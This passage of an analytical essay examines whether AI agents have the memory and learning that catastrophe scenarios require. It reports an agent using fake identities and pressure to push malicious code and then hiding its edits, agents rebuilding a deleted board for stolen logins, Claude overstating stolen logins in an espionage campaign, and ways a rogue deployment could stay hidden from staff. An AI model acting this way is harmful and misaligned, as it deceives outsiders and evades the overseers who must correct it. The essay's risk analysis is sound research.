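| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had turned off their cyber safeguards, which matter a lot in public use. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other limits of the test. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. It was small and had no real users, and the goal was narrow. A setup error also gave the models better starting access than AISI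 had intended.

These runs don't show how often the models would have succeeded without the error or against a security team. The comparison between versions is more reliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. Replacing the model raised the success rate from zero to 100%.

The agents also learned a lot within each run. AISI found that they formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen any of this behaviour on its earlier ranges. An agent that began with only a goal and a connection took control of the most sensitive part of the network, and nothing it learned had to persist after the run.

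A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, while the largest context windows mentioned earlier hold about a million. Such totals often count the same text many times, because an agent rereads its context at every step. Even so, an agent probably needs summaries or working files to carry information through a run that long. In practice, one long session may therefore differ less from several sessions joined by notes than the definitions suggest.

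### Actions that nobody had authorised

In the network test, the agents followed AISI's instructions. A series of AISI tests in July 2026 gives better evidence of what AI might do without such instructions. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a security challenge. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the internet. Agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of their 43 runs, and agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of their 35 runs.

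In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

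AISI contributed to this by giving the agents open internet access, disabling the developers' filters and not telling the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't say how well the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

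In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says of the incident, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and worries that talk of going rogue hides the human decisions behind it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, is more alarmed because similar behaviour has appeared at several companies that have strong financial reasons to prevent it. Both points seem right, because people set the goal and removed the safeguards, but nobody asked for fake identities.

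Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models could tell they were in a test. If the models could tell, the improvement might not carry over to ordinary use.

The agents had little to learn, because they got the goal from the task and already had the skills to deceive someone. According to AISI, the deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task. So a model doesn't need lasting learning to do harmful things that nobody told it to do. The incident doesn't show that these models have long-term aims of their own, which a planned seizure of power would require.

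But some of the agents had a kind of memory. One left public messages with instructions for reusing the accounts and materials it had created, and later agents found and used them. Scientific American reports a more elaborate case at OpenAI, in which agents involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, turned an internal system into a message board. They used it for weeks to share stolen login details and assignments. OpenAI rebuilt the system and deleted the board, but the agents recreated the board by another method and carried on. Freezing a model's weights can't prevent this, because the records are stored outside the model.

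### What the sceptics can still say

A sceptic can reply that these tasks were bounded, easy to check or undefended. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains about people who promise to reconsider once AI does some dramatic thing and then, when it does, name another. That complaint is fair against anyone who had promised to change their mind when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. But the limits of the tests still matter, because the catastrophe scenarios include long, ambiguous and contested work.

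The tasks were bounded, but that is only partly reassuring. The network runs lasted hours or a few days, while the scenarios last weeks or years. But many long plans consist of short tasks, and agents can do each task in a separate session if the results carry over to the next. OpenAI's agents worked this way for weeks.

An agent can find out right away whether a new copy of itself is running or a payment has arrived. It's much harder for it to tell whether an engineer has become suspicious, and by the time it finds out, it may be too late to correct the mistake that caused the suspicion.

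The lack of defenders is the most important limit. Nobody was trying to stop the agents that broke into the hardened network. In July people did stop them, when a maintainer rejected the code and AISI ended all the runs within an hour of raising the alarm. But the unsanctioned activity had begun three days before the alarm, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) also describes tighter control of internet access and live monitoring, both in place by October, so an agent that relied on July's conditions would have had to find another way.

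Taken with the copying experiments by Air and colleagues, this evidence covers breaking into networks and installing working copies elsewhere, at least where nobody fights back. Several steps of the scenarios remain uncovered:

- earning an income for months and keeping the clients who provide it
- hiding a rogue deployment from staff who are actively looking for it
- surviving after cloud companies and investigators change their methods
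- carrying out a plan with many stages, each of which depends on the last
- directing a whole research programme, including the choice of questions

Most of these steps call for durable memory or adaptation to opponents, and only the research programme might call for new skills.

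## Durable memory: records that outlast a session

More of the catastrophe scenarios require durable memory than any other ability. Ordinary software can already provide it, since any agent that can save a file can keep records. Benefiting from those records is harder, because a fact the agent learns in March changes what it does in May only if it decides to record the fact, writes it down accurately, stores it safely, finds it again and acts on it.

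Agents keep records in several forms. A note file is plain text that the scaffold often loads at the start of every session. A skill file holds instructions for one type of job, and the agent opens it when such a job comes up. Having a skill file doesn't prove that an agent has acquired the skill. A searchable memory bank returns the entries that best match a query. Summaries are also records when they replace older text as the context window fills up, a process developers call compaction.

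### Where each step fails

Deciding what to record is hard because the agent doesn't yet know what will matter. *KVMem* (2026), a paper on agents with million-token workspaces, contains a short proof of this. Let C(H) be the summary of a history H. The summary leaves things out, so two different histories, H₁ and H₂, can have the same summary:

*C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂*

If two histories have the same summary but a later question has a different answer in each, an agent that has only the summary can't answer correctly in both cases. Suppose the farm-machinery wholesaler's agent sets up invoicing for a dealer who insists on paper copies, and the summary reads "invoicing set up". The summary would be the same for a dealer who insisted on email.

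The agent also has to work out what a new session would know without any notes. This is hard because a model can't easily tell whether it knows something from its training, which every instance shares, or from the current conversation, which a new session won't have. The blog post *Prosaic Continual Learning* attributes many of the useless memories that chat products have saved to this difficulty.

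Writing the record down also introduces errors. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries tend to lose exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first. For example, a summary may correctly say that a cancer drug works against several related enzymes but omit the measurements of how well it works against each.

Summaries also lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing computer programs under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write something original. The rules appeared once, at the start. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two, even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Each summary draws on the one before, so a lost rule rarely comes back. Claude Opus 4.6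 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions in which people gave instructions along the way. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. So an agent may remember its task but forget the limits on it. Such forgetting can't be why agents started cheating in the experiment, though, because those that cheated had started before the first summary.

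Storage is the easiest step. Its main weakness is that others may be able to change or delete the files, as OpenAI did when it removed its agents' message board. Researchers at Cisco showed that a malicious software package could rewrite a coding agent's memory files and that the changes would persist across sessions.

An agent with a complete record still has to find the right part of it. Salle and colleagues tried saving the complete history to a file before each summary and telling the agent where the file was. Scores didn't improve, and on one set of tasks GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. A complete archive is therefore not enough to make an agent perform better, though the agents in these tests may seldom have needed the old material.

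An agent can also ignore a record that is already in its context. *Slipstream* (2026) cites measurements in which models' accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% as their context grew, even though it still contained all the relevant information. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that see a command fail and later try a nearly identical one, or that read a requirement early on and violate it while fixing something else.

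The remedy was a second agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, that watched the first one work, kept notes and interrupted only when a reminder seemed useful. With this help, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on command-line tasks and from 55.0% to 61.8% on customer-service tasks. Some of that gain may have come from the second agent being a stronger model, since Opus 4.6 gained only about 2.5 points on each set of tasks when it was also the working agent. Well-chosen reminders worked better than constant reminders or showing the agent all the notes.

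*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole cycle with 701 tasks, each spread over several linked sessions. In a shopping task, for example, an agent has to choose products that are compatible with what it bought in earlier sessions. Agents that scored near the maximum on recall tests completed few of these tasks. A recall question such as "What size was the television?" is easier because it identifies the fact the agent has to look for.

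A memory can be poor even when each step usually works. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps works 90% of the time and that failures are independent. A given fact then has its intended effect 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If each step works 99% of the time, the figure rises to 95%. Some failures are also easier to recover from than others. An agent that misses a note on Tuesday may still find it on Wednesday, but a fact it never wrote down is lost unless the agent can learn it again.

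### How much a summary costs

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single summary of an agent's history reduces its success rate. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts and interrupted each one partway through. A model summarised the history to a tenth of its length, and the agent continued from the summary, with no more steps than the original run had needed to finish. The success rate dropped to 56.7% on average across twelve summarising models. With the best summariser, Claude Opus 5, it was 68.5%.

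When a summary left something out, the agent tended to repeat finished work, often until it ran out of steps. When a summary presented a guess as fact, the agent was more likely to commit to an answer without checking it.

Salle and colleagues also found that models with million-token windows scored about the same however often they had to summarise. This seems inconsistent with the results above, but the agents in that study had hours to recover from a bad summary, didn't have to compress their summaries to a tenth and, more importantly, had their work on disk. Chen and colleagues also found that having work on disk helped. In programming tasks, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1% as the interruption came later, because more of the program was already saved in files. In web research, later interruptions reduced success from 52.9% to 34.6%, because the evidence existed only in the context window.

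An agent can therefore rely on its surroundings for much of what it would otherwise have to remember, but not for things that leave no trace there, such as the excuses a rogue deployment has given to staff.

### A hundred days of work

Imagine an agent that produces 200,000 tokens a day, counting everything it reads and writes, and has a context window of a million tokens. (The figures are illustrative.) The window is full after five days. After *d* days, the largest share of the record that fits in the window is:

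*1,000,000 ÷ (200,000 × d) = 5 ÷ d*

The agent also needs room for the day's work, so the last column of the table shows the share that fits if it keeps half the window free.

| Days of work | Total record (tokens) | Largest share that fits | Share with half the window free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 million | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 4 million | 25% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 20 million | 5% | 2.5% |
| 365 | 73 million | 1.4% | 0.7% |

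After 100 days the full record is 20 million tokens, or about 80 megabytes of text, which any phone could store. But at most 5% of it can directly influence the agent's next decision. Summarising the whole record to fit in half the window would mean cutting it to a fortieth of its length, whereas Chen and colleagues tested a cut to a tenth.

The agent would do better to be selective. If it writes 2,000 tokens of notes a day, its notes will fill a fifth of the window after 100 days. Everything else stays on disk, and the agent uses the notes to find it. This could work well, because most of the 20 million tokens are probably web pages and program output that nobody will need again. It fails when the agent leaves something out of its notes on day 12 because it seems trivial, and it later turns out to be important. A window ten times as large would hold half the record on day 100, but the record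 would keep growing, and models already make poorer use of a very full window.

### When memory makes answers worse

Remembering more isn't always an improvement. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested what happens when a chat assistant has stored facts about its user that it ought to ignore. Each of their 500 samples pairs a question with a set of 4 to 16 memories:

- In 200 samples, some memories come from an unrelated part of the user's life, and the assistant fails if they distort its answer. The worst leaks were from memories about education into answers about health.
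- In another 200, the memories include the user's beliefs or self-image, and the assistant fails if it bends an objective answer to agree with them.
- In the remaining 100, the memories are useful, and the assistant fails if it doesn't use them properly.

For the two harmful kinds, each model answered three times, and any bad answer counted as a failure. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for leaks and 98% for undue agreement. For useful memories, it was 16.5%. GPT-5.2 was the best at avoiding both harms, but it failed 4% of the time on leaks and 59% on undue agreement, and it missed useful memories more often than many other models.

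The researchers had a program search for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these percentages don't describe everyday use. Counting the worst of three answers raises the rates further. Still, the memories clearly contributed, because undue agreement fell substantially when the researchers switched them off.

Showing the model fewer memories has a drawback too, because helpful ones can be left out. When a filter passed on only memories that closely matched the question, leaks fell from 50% to 0% and undue agreement from 88% to 14%. But failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%, so the assistant became safer mainly because the filter withheld nearly all memories.

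PersistBench tests chat assistants, not agents that carry out long plans. An agent might have a similar problem with its own notes, though nobody has shown this with PersistBench. For example, it might record that a security team is careless and then keep agreeing with that note.

### What records add to a dangerous plan

The best-documented case of an AI using stored records in a real attack dates from September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The report describes it as keeping "persistent operational context across sessions spanning multiple days", so nobody had to reconstruct its progress by hand when work resumed. Files of structured notes listed what Claude had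 found, which logins it had collected and how far each attack had got. The notes also let one human operator take over from another.

The report is less clear about what kept the records. It credits Claude in one passage, but in another it says the attackers' software tracked the state of each attack and combined results from different sessions. Both count as durable memory here, since a scaffold is part of an agent. But people built that scaffold and approved the main steps, such as the use of stolen logins. The campaign shows that simple text files can keep a multi-day operation coherent, but it doesn't show an AI system setting up such an operation for itself.

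*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) later compared this campaign with hundreds of other cases of misuse at Anthropic. The campaign received the highest possible risk score, although it used about as many attack techniques as dozens of medium-risk cases. It differed from them in how the attackers had chained the stages together. Saved state is part of that chaining, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference it accounts for.

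By 2026 other groups were working in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Chinese-speaking operators who saved target lists, stolen logins and standing instructions between sessions, so each session picked up where the last had stopped. Findings from each round of scouting went into a shared project memory and widened the target list for the next round, so the records also shaped what the agents did next. In a separate Russian operation, skill files preserved good procedures and guided much of the work, and the human operator stepped in mainly to improve those files.

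A third case had much more human involvement. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) describes a single operator who broke into nine Mexican government agencies in about seven weeks. The operator typed 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, or about 32 per session, and the AI ran 5,317 commands. A person was therefore always available to give the model any context it had lost. An autonomous agent would have to get that context from records.

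Records would also let an agent working alone follow a plan for weeks, pick up where earlier instances left off, and repeat fewer failed attempts. They can carry goals from one instance to another as well.

A rogue deployment would also need records to stay hidden. Staying hidden depends largely on remembering what not to touch or mention, and a cover story depends on exact details. Agents lose this sort of information most easily. An agent can preserve it by copying it word for word into a file, but this creates evidence that investigators can find. Investigators know so much about the Mexican case because they recovered the attacker's materials from the servers used in it.

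Records can also be false. In the 2025 campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. If an unsupervised agent saves a claim like that as a fact, every later session starts from the mistake. An agent can also learn from a log of failed attempts what to avoid, but not what would work, particularly when a defender keeps changing the defenses.

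### Whether notes and a long context are enough

Some people think that good notes and a large context window can replace most of what people want from continual learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a method in which the model, after each task, writes a few short notes that stay in its context, plus detailed documentation it can look up. The post estimates that a model doing ten tasks a day, with 1,000 tokens of notes for each, would take 50 days to fill the half of a million-token window set aside for notes. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and shorten them. Developers could also train models to write better notes by scoring how well a new instance performs with them.

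The writer Dean Ball came to a similar view in February 2026 after using coding agents. While planning a project, Claude Opus 4.6 looked through Ball's older work without being told to. In an unrelated project from two months earlier, it found that a dataset had needed an extra preparation step before a tool could use it, and it included that step in the new plan. Ball compared this to what a software engineer learns over weeks on the job. This is a good example of an agent finding a record on its own, but it is one person's experience, and it comes from programming, where files preserve a lot of information.

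Zvi Mowshowitz added a practical argument that same month. A company that trains its own lessons into a model's weights has to repeat the training whenever a new model comes out, or stay a version behind, whereas notes carry over immediately. He expected skill files and context to be easily good enough, and thought this would be clear by the end of 2026. That forecast has held up fairly well for programming, but it looks premature for work that leaves few traces outside the context window, since the best summariser Chen and colleagues tested in November still lost almost a third of the tasks.

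The main objection to notes is that they don't give understanding. One reader of *Prosaic Continual Learning* replied that relying too heavily on notes feels like being a goldfish, whereas an expert knows the field. Some people conclude that understanding has to be in the weights. Another reader argued that a model can play chess passably after reading the rules and some sample games, but that no model can reach the level of the best human players by reading.

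The post's author answered that a model could write down its mistakes and the reasons for them after each game, so that each new instance would play better than the last. The author also suggested that people need long-term memory partly because they can keep only about ten things in mind at once, while a model with a million-token window doesn't have that limit. Written notes may well work for mistakes that a sentence can describe, such as leaving the queen undefended. The proposal is much less convincing for a strong player's sense that a position is slightly worse than it looks, which even the player may be unable to put into words.

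The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the post concedes that notes supply information and that real gains in intelligence have to wait for the next model. That limit matters a great deal for an agent that must invent something new, but much less for one whose plan consists of hacking, persuasion and bookkeeping, which it could already do when it was released.

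## Persistent knowledge: facts and concepts the model absorbs

An agent can use a note only while the note is in its context window, but knowledge in the weights is available at every step, even when nobody thinks to look it up.

If someone asks which unit the farm-machinery wholesaler's database uses for the price of a fuse, an agent with good notes can easily answer, because it knows from the question what to search for. But the sales manager might ask for a list of products cheap enough to give away at a trade fair, without mentioning units. An agent that has absorbed the database's conventions will read a stored price of 450 as $4.50 and put the fuse on the list. An agent that only has a note saying prices are in cents, and doesn't open it, will read the price as $450 and leave the fuse out.

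*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* presents a test called ImprintBench that separates memorising new information from internalising it. Besides plain recall, its questions check whether a system can:

- replace a belief that has gone out of date
- work out what an indirect reference means, such as "the dealer who complained about the gearboxes"
- combine a new fact with older knowledge
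- use a fact that matters to a question but isn't mentioned in it
- recognise what it doesn't know

The material comes from news events, changes to open-source software and users' changing personal histories. Systems that looked things up and systems that trained on the new material both failed systematically, so training a fact into the weights doesn't guarantee that the model can use it flexibly. Many other tests can't detect this problem. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that they often give the system a ready-made history and test it on that, which shows that the system can retrieve its records but usually not that it has learned anything.

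### How new material gets into the weights

The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on the wholesaler's handbook, which makes it more likely to produce the handbook's sentences. The model may learn these sentences without learning what follows from them, so developers can also have a model write out inferences from the handbook and train on those.

Another method, context distillation, trains a model to answer without a document as it would have answered with the document in view. Let *c* be the handbook, *x* a question, θ₀ the original weights and θ the new ones. Training looks for a θ such that:

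*p(answer | x; θ) ≈ p(answer | c, x; θ₀)*

Distillation can transfer only what the model understood from reading the handbook, so it transfers nothing useful if the model couldn't make sense of the text.

A developer can also restrict training to selected parts of the model, or freeze all the original weights and train a small added component. Both methods limit damage to the model's existing knowledge, but they may also limit how much it can learn.

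The damage occurs because the same weights serve many purposes. Let L_old be the model's error on old tasks and L_new its error on the new material. The gradients g_old and g_new list how steeply each error rises as each weight increases. A small training step of size η that reduces L_new changes the old error by roughly:

*change in L_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)*

If the two gradients are unrelated, their product is close to zero and performance on the old tasks barely changes. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and the error on the old tasks, L_old, rises. If they point in similar directions, learning the new material improves the old tasks too. Ordinary fine-tuning never measures L_old, so nothing stops it from rising. To limit the rise, developers can mix old examples into the new training data, or penalise the model when its answers move too far from those it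 used to give.

Without such precautions, the loss can be quick. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) describes a model that learned one set of procedures after another. Immediately after training on a set, it got between 77% and 84% of the tasks exactly right, depending on the training method. After further training on other material, it quickly lost the ability to do them without instructions in view.

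How much a model forgets also depends on the training algorithm. Evolution strategies try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score better. This takes less computer memory than calculating gradients, which would make them attractive for learning during use. But Abdi, Gupta and colleagues found in *Evolutionary Strategies at Scale lead to Catastrophic Forgetting* that the method performed nearly as well as a standard one on mathematics and reasoning, but the model lost a significant amount of its earlier abilities.

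### Why larger models forget less

Continual learning researchers once treated forgetting as their central problem, but the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen thinks this emphasis turned out to be a mistake. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), he observes that developers train a language model in several stages on very different material. If each stage erased the one before, the final model wouldn't work.

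It works partly because models are now larger. Earlier researchers mostly studied small networks, sometimes only a few layers deep, and trained them on many tasks. In wider networks, the gradients for different tasks tend to be sparser and closer to perpendicular, so the product in the formula above is closer to zero. Broad training beforehand also helps, and it helps more as models grow. A 1993 conference paper had already reported that training a network on related tasks first made it forget less later.

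Forgetting can also look worse than it is. Several studies that Lampinen cites found that a network's inner layers still held information about an old task after performance on that task had collapsed. Retraining only the output layers restored much of the performance. A developer can do this retraining, but without it, a deployed agent still can't use the lost ability.

The opposite problem is loss of plasticity, in which earlier training makes a network worse at learning later tasks. Common techniques already reduce it, and it may partly result from experiments that switch abruptly between tasks.

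Lampinen sees language models' remaining weakness as building new learning on old. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and the new concept may improve their understanding of earlier ones. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they don't learn an unfamiliar field as efficiently or reliably as that training would suggest. They can often learn a task from examples in the context window, but there is no general method for carrying that learning into later work.

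He sees two ways forward. Developers might combine notes, retrieval and distillation. The main obstacles would then be cost and the difficulty of updating a model often, or differently for each user, and these should shrink as smaller models become more capable. Alternatively, developers might have to remove the sharp boundary between what a model learns in its context and what it learns in its weights. Brains also have several learning systems, but these overlap and work over periods ranging from milliseconds to a lifetime.

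### Eight methods on one small model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* reports the most direct comparison of these approaches. Each method started from the same model, Qwen3-8B, which has about eight billion weights, and went through a series of stages. After each stage, the researchers tested the model on all the others.

| Approach | Methods | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing better prompts | GEPA, ACE | The instructions, or a list of tips; the weights stay fixed |
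| Training on examples | SFT, SDFT | All the weights; SDFT also pulls the model towards its own earlier answers |
| Learning from scored attempts | GRPO, SDPO | All the weights |
| Compressing context | Cartridges, In-place TTT | A small added component, or temporary adjustments to some weights |

In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then about biology, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. The model's weights never changed under GEPA, so the forgetting happened entirely in its instructions. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting level in all three subjects. The two compression methods learned little. Answers in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been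 a loss of formatting habits rather than knowledge.

Another experiment used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. A good learner should replace the outdated facts and leave the rest alone. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, reaching 0.24 out of 1 in the last period, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT, which had done very well across subjects, seemed to damage existing knowledge, as its score on unchanged facts halved from about 0.30 to 0.15.

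Much of that damage disappeared when the researchers cleaned the data. Many of the "changes" were only reformatting or reordered lists. With these removed and partial credit given for nearly correct answers, SDFT no longer harmed recall of the unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones either. GRPO and SDPO did best on changed facts, scoring about 0.22 compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, a small gain from training on 500 facts at a time. However, the methods that updated all the weights saw each fact only once, and a developer who wanted a model to know something would probably repeat it.

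In another experiment, the model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days, training on one year at a time from 2015 to 2020. Useful signals in such reports are weak, and some stop working as markets change. GRPO did badly because it reinforced lucky guesses. SDFT's accuracy on future years reached about 62%, up from about 50%. This is weak evidence of improvement because each year had only 50 test reports, so 62% on one year means 31 correct answers where guessing would average 25.

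The last experiment involved chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A list of tips raised a larger model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's successful runs raised its success on three-step chains from zero to 40%, but only to 6.7% on ten-step chains.

The paper concludes that continual learning is not a single capability because different situations call for opposing behaviour. A learner should change what it knows slowly when the evidence is noisy, but at once when a fact is corrected. SDFT's pull towards earlier answers helps with noisy evidence and hinders learning corrected facts. The argument still holds on the cleaned data, though the ranking of methods may not apply to frontier models, which are far larger and so probably forget less.

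### Byrnes's linear algebra argument

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a more basic objection to replacing weight updates with notes and long contexts. He argued in 2026 that people confuse keeping track of information with building new knowledge, and that no system of notes could substitute for the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes a leading expert. His standard for real continual learning is AlphaZero, a program that started from random weights and became an expert at board games by playing against itself.

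The wholesaler's agent rarely needs learning of this kind. The rule about cents is a new fact, but it uses only concepts the model already has. Byrnes illustrates what happens when the concepts are missing by imagining someone from 30,000 BC who has a database drawn from a thousand textbooks and the job of inventing a cheaper laser scanner. One entry states a limit on the energy of a pulsed laser beam. This person doesn't know what a laser is, or a pulse in this sense, or a nanosecond, and the entries that explain these terms use other terms that are just as unfamiliar.

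His main thought experiment applies this to a language model. A developer trains a model from scratch on data that contains no linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices, which are grids of numbers) and nothing that depends on it. The developer then puts one or more linear algebra textbooks into the context window and asks hard questions that the books don't directly answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, however long it reasoned.

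The argument depends on how a model produces text. For each new token, the model runs the text so far through a stack of layers, in what is called a forward pass. Each layer works on the results of the layers below it, and within a pass nothing travels from a later layer back to an earlier one. The first layer therefore starts from scratch, with the same weights as before, and whatever the model worked out about matrices has to come from the layers between the first layer and the output.

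A model's layers might work out several unrelated things at once, but some concepts depend on earlier ones. Nobody can understand eigenvectors (directions that a matrix stretches without turning) before understanding what it means to multiply by a matrix. Suppose a model has 100 layers and needs ten of them to form one new concept from earlier ones. In a single pass, it could build a chain of at most ten new concepts. It couldn't learn a field with longer chains in one pass, even if the entire textbook fit in its context window.

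A student with the same books would also be baffled at first, but over several weeks her brain would change, and sentences that had meant nothing to her would start to make sense. Her notes would be useful to her because she had changed while writing them. The same notes wouldn't have helped her much on the first day.

Byrnes also doubts that a model could acquire this ability by imitating learners. A model might learn to copy how a game-playing program plays at each stage as it improves over a million rounds. But once the model's weights are frozen, it would have to reproduce in its temporary calculations what millions of weight updates do to another network. He thinks this is impractical and expects real continual learning to come from an algorithm that changes the weights.

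As everyday evidence, he points out that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, that models fall back on familiar ideas when the work is very original, and that they struggle with large private codebases full of unusual interconnections. These observations fit his view, but they also fit others. Companies would pay for good training data anyway, because every user benefits from it, and models have trouble using long contexts even when all the concepts are familiar.

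MIT's *Study could lead to LLMs that are better at complex reasoning* describes briefly updating a model's weights on a few examples of a difficult puzzle before it answered. This raised accuracy as much as sixfold over methods that only put examples in the context window, with the largest gains on structured patterns and completely unfamiliar types of data. The model then returned to its original state, so it gained no persistent knowledge, but even temporary weight changes helped it more than having the examples in context alone.

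### What written reasoning can carry forward

In the discussion under Byrnes's essay, one participant accepted that current models would fail the linear algebra test but doubted that all models built this way must fail. The limit on layers applies to a single forward pass. When the model writes down a conclusion, the last layer's result becomes text that the first layer can process on the next pass. A model could work out what a matrix does, explain it clearly in familiar terms, and use that explanation to work on the next concept. Training could reward it for writing explanations that its early layers can process quickly, for trying several versions, and for recognizing when it hasn't understood.

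Byrnes replied that the model's written reasoning is just more text like the textbooks, which already explain that a matrix represents a transformation. He thinks no text could explain eigenvectors within one forward pass to a model with no prior exposure to linear algebra.

Resolving the dispute depends on how well new concepts can be compressed. If a short phrase in familiar words can stand in for "matrix", the model can use its layers for whatever comes next. If it has to work out what each phrase means every time, and this takes more layers with each concept added, it will run out of layers. Human textbooks don't settle the question because they were written for readers who learn between chapters. A model might write a textbook that suits it better, but nobody knows how much better.

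The same participant also replied that AI research may not need such deep chains of new concepts, and this reply matters more for dangerous scenarios. Models already know the well-developed ideas of statistics, machine learning and performance engineering from training, and many improvements may need only small extensions of them. Patel said something similar when he answered Ord's doubts about whether AI could open up new fields. Byrnes himself warns readers not to conclude from his argument that language models are stupid or could never lead to superintelligence.

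### The experiment nobody has run

The thought experiment could be run for real with a large model trained without linear algebra, a context window that holds several textbooks, and plenty of room for written reasoning. It would also need a comparison that Byrnes doesn't describe, in which a copy of the model trains on the textbooks before answering the same questions. If only the trained copy succeeded, Byrnes would be right about the weights. If both models succeeded, he would be wrong. If both failed, a few textbooks might be too little to learn from.

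Byrnes says nobody has done this. It would be expensive, and removing linear algebra would be difficult because physics, statistics, computer graphics and machine learning all use it heavily. Developers who filter dangerous subjects out of training data face a related question about how much of those subjects a model can later learn.

The nearest experiment, in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), tested programming in a model with 13 billion weights, trained on text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. The model was given some short Python programs as examples and 100 attempts at each new problem. It did far worse than models trained on the web, and all its correct answers were single-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most impressive case, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter, it wrote the decoder by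 changing a plus sign to a minus.

This seems to support Byrnes, but the test was too limited to be strong evidence. Talkie's context window holds 2,048 tokens, or a few pages, according to its download page, *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, so it was tested without a textbook in context. Talkie is also small, and Levine and colleagues found that such models improve at the task slowly but steadily with size. Some later text had also slipped into the training data, since talkie knew about the division of Germany after the Second World War.

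### Which steps can rely on looking things up

Most of the unfamiliar material in the catastrophe scenarios is more like the wholesaler's price rule than linear algebra. A client's accounts, a cloud company's terms of service and a ministry's chain of command are new to the model, but it knows what accounts, contracts and ministries are. Agents that copy themselves and earn money can look these things up. They will sometimes miss a fact because nothing prompted them to search for it, and they may lose a client as a result, but they can find another client.

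Such mistakes are more serious in a rogue deployment or a planned seizure of power. An agent may know from its notes that a certain server sends a daily report to the security team, yet fail to connect this with a file it is about to move to that server. Absorbed knowledge would make such mistakes less likely, but to get it the agents would have to train a model on the company's internal material, which takes computing power and creates another process to hide. The company might do this training for them, since it has an ordinary business reason to want its coding agents to know its systems. Any copy that later escaped supervision would start with that knowledge.

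A broadly trained model has already absorbed most of the science behind weapons made by known methods. If developers have filtered some of it out, documents should be enough to supply a missing procedure, as long as the model understands the concepts involved. Byrnes's argument suggests that documents would work much less well if a whole field were missing.

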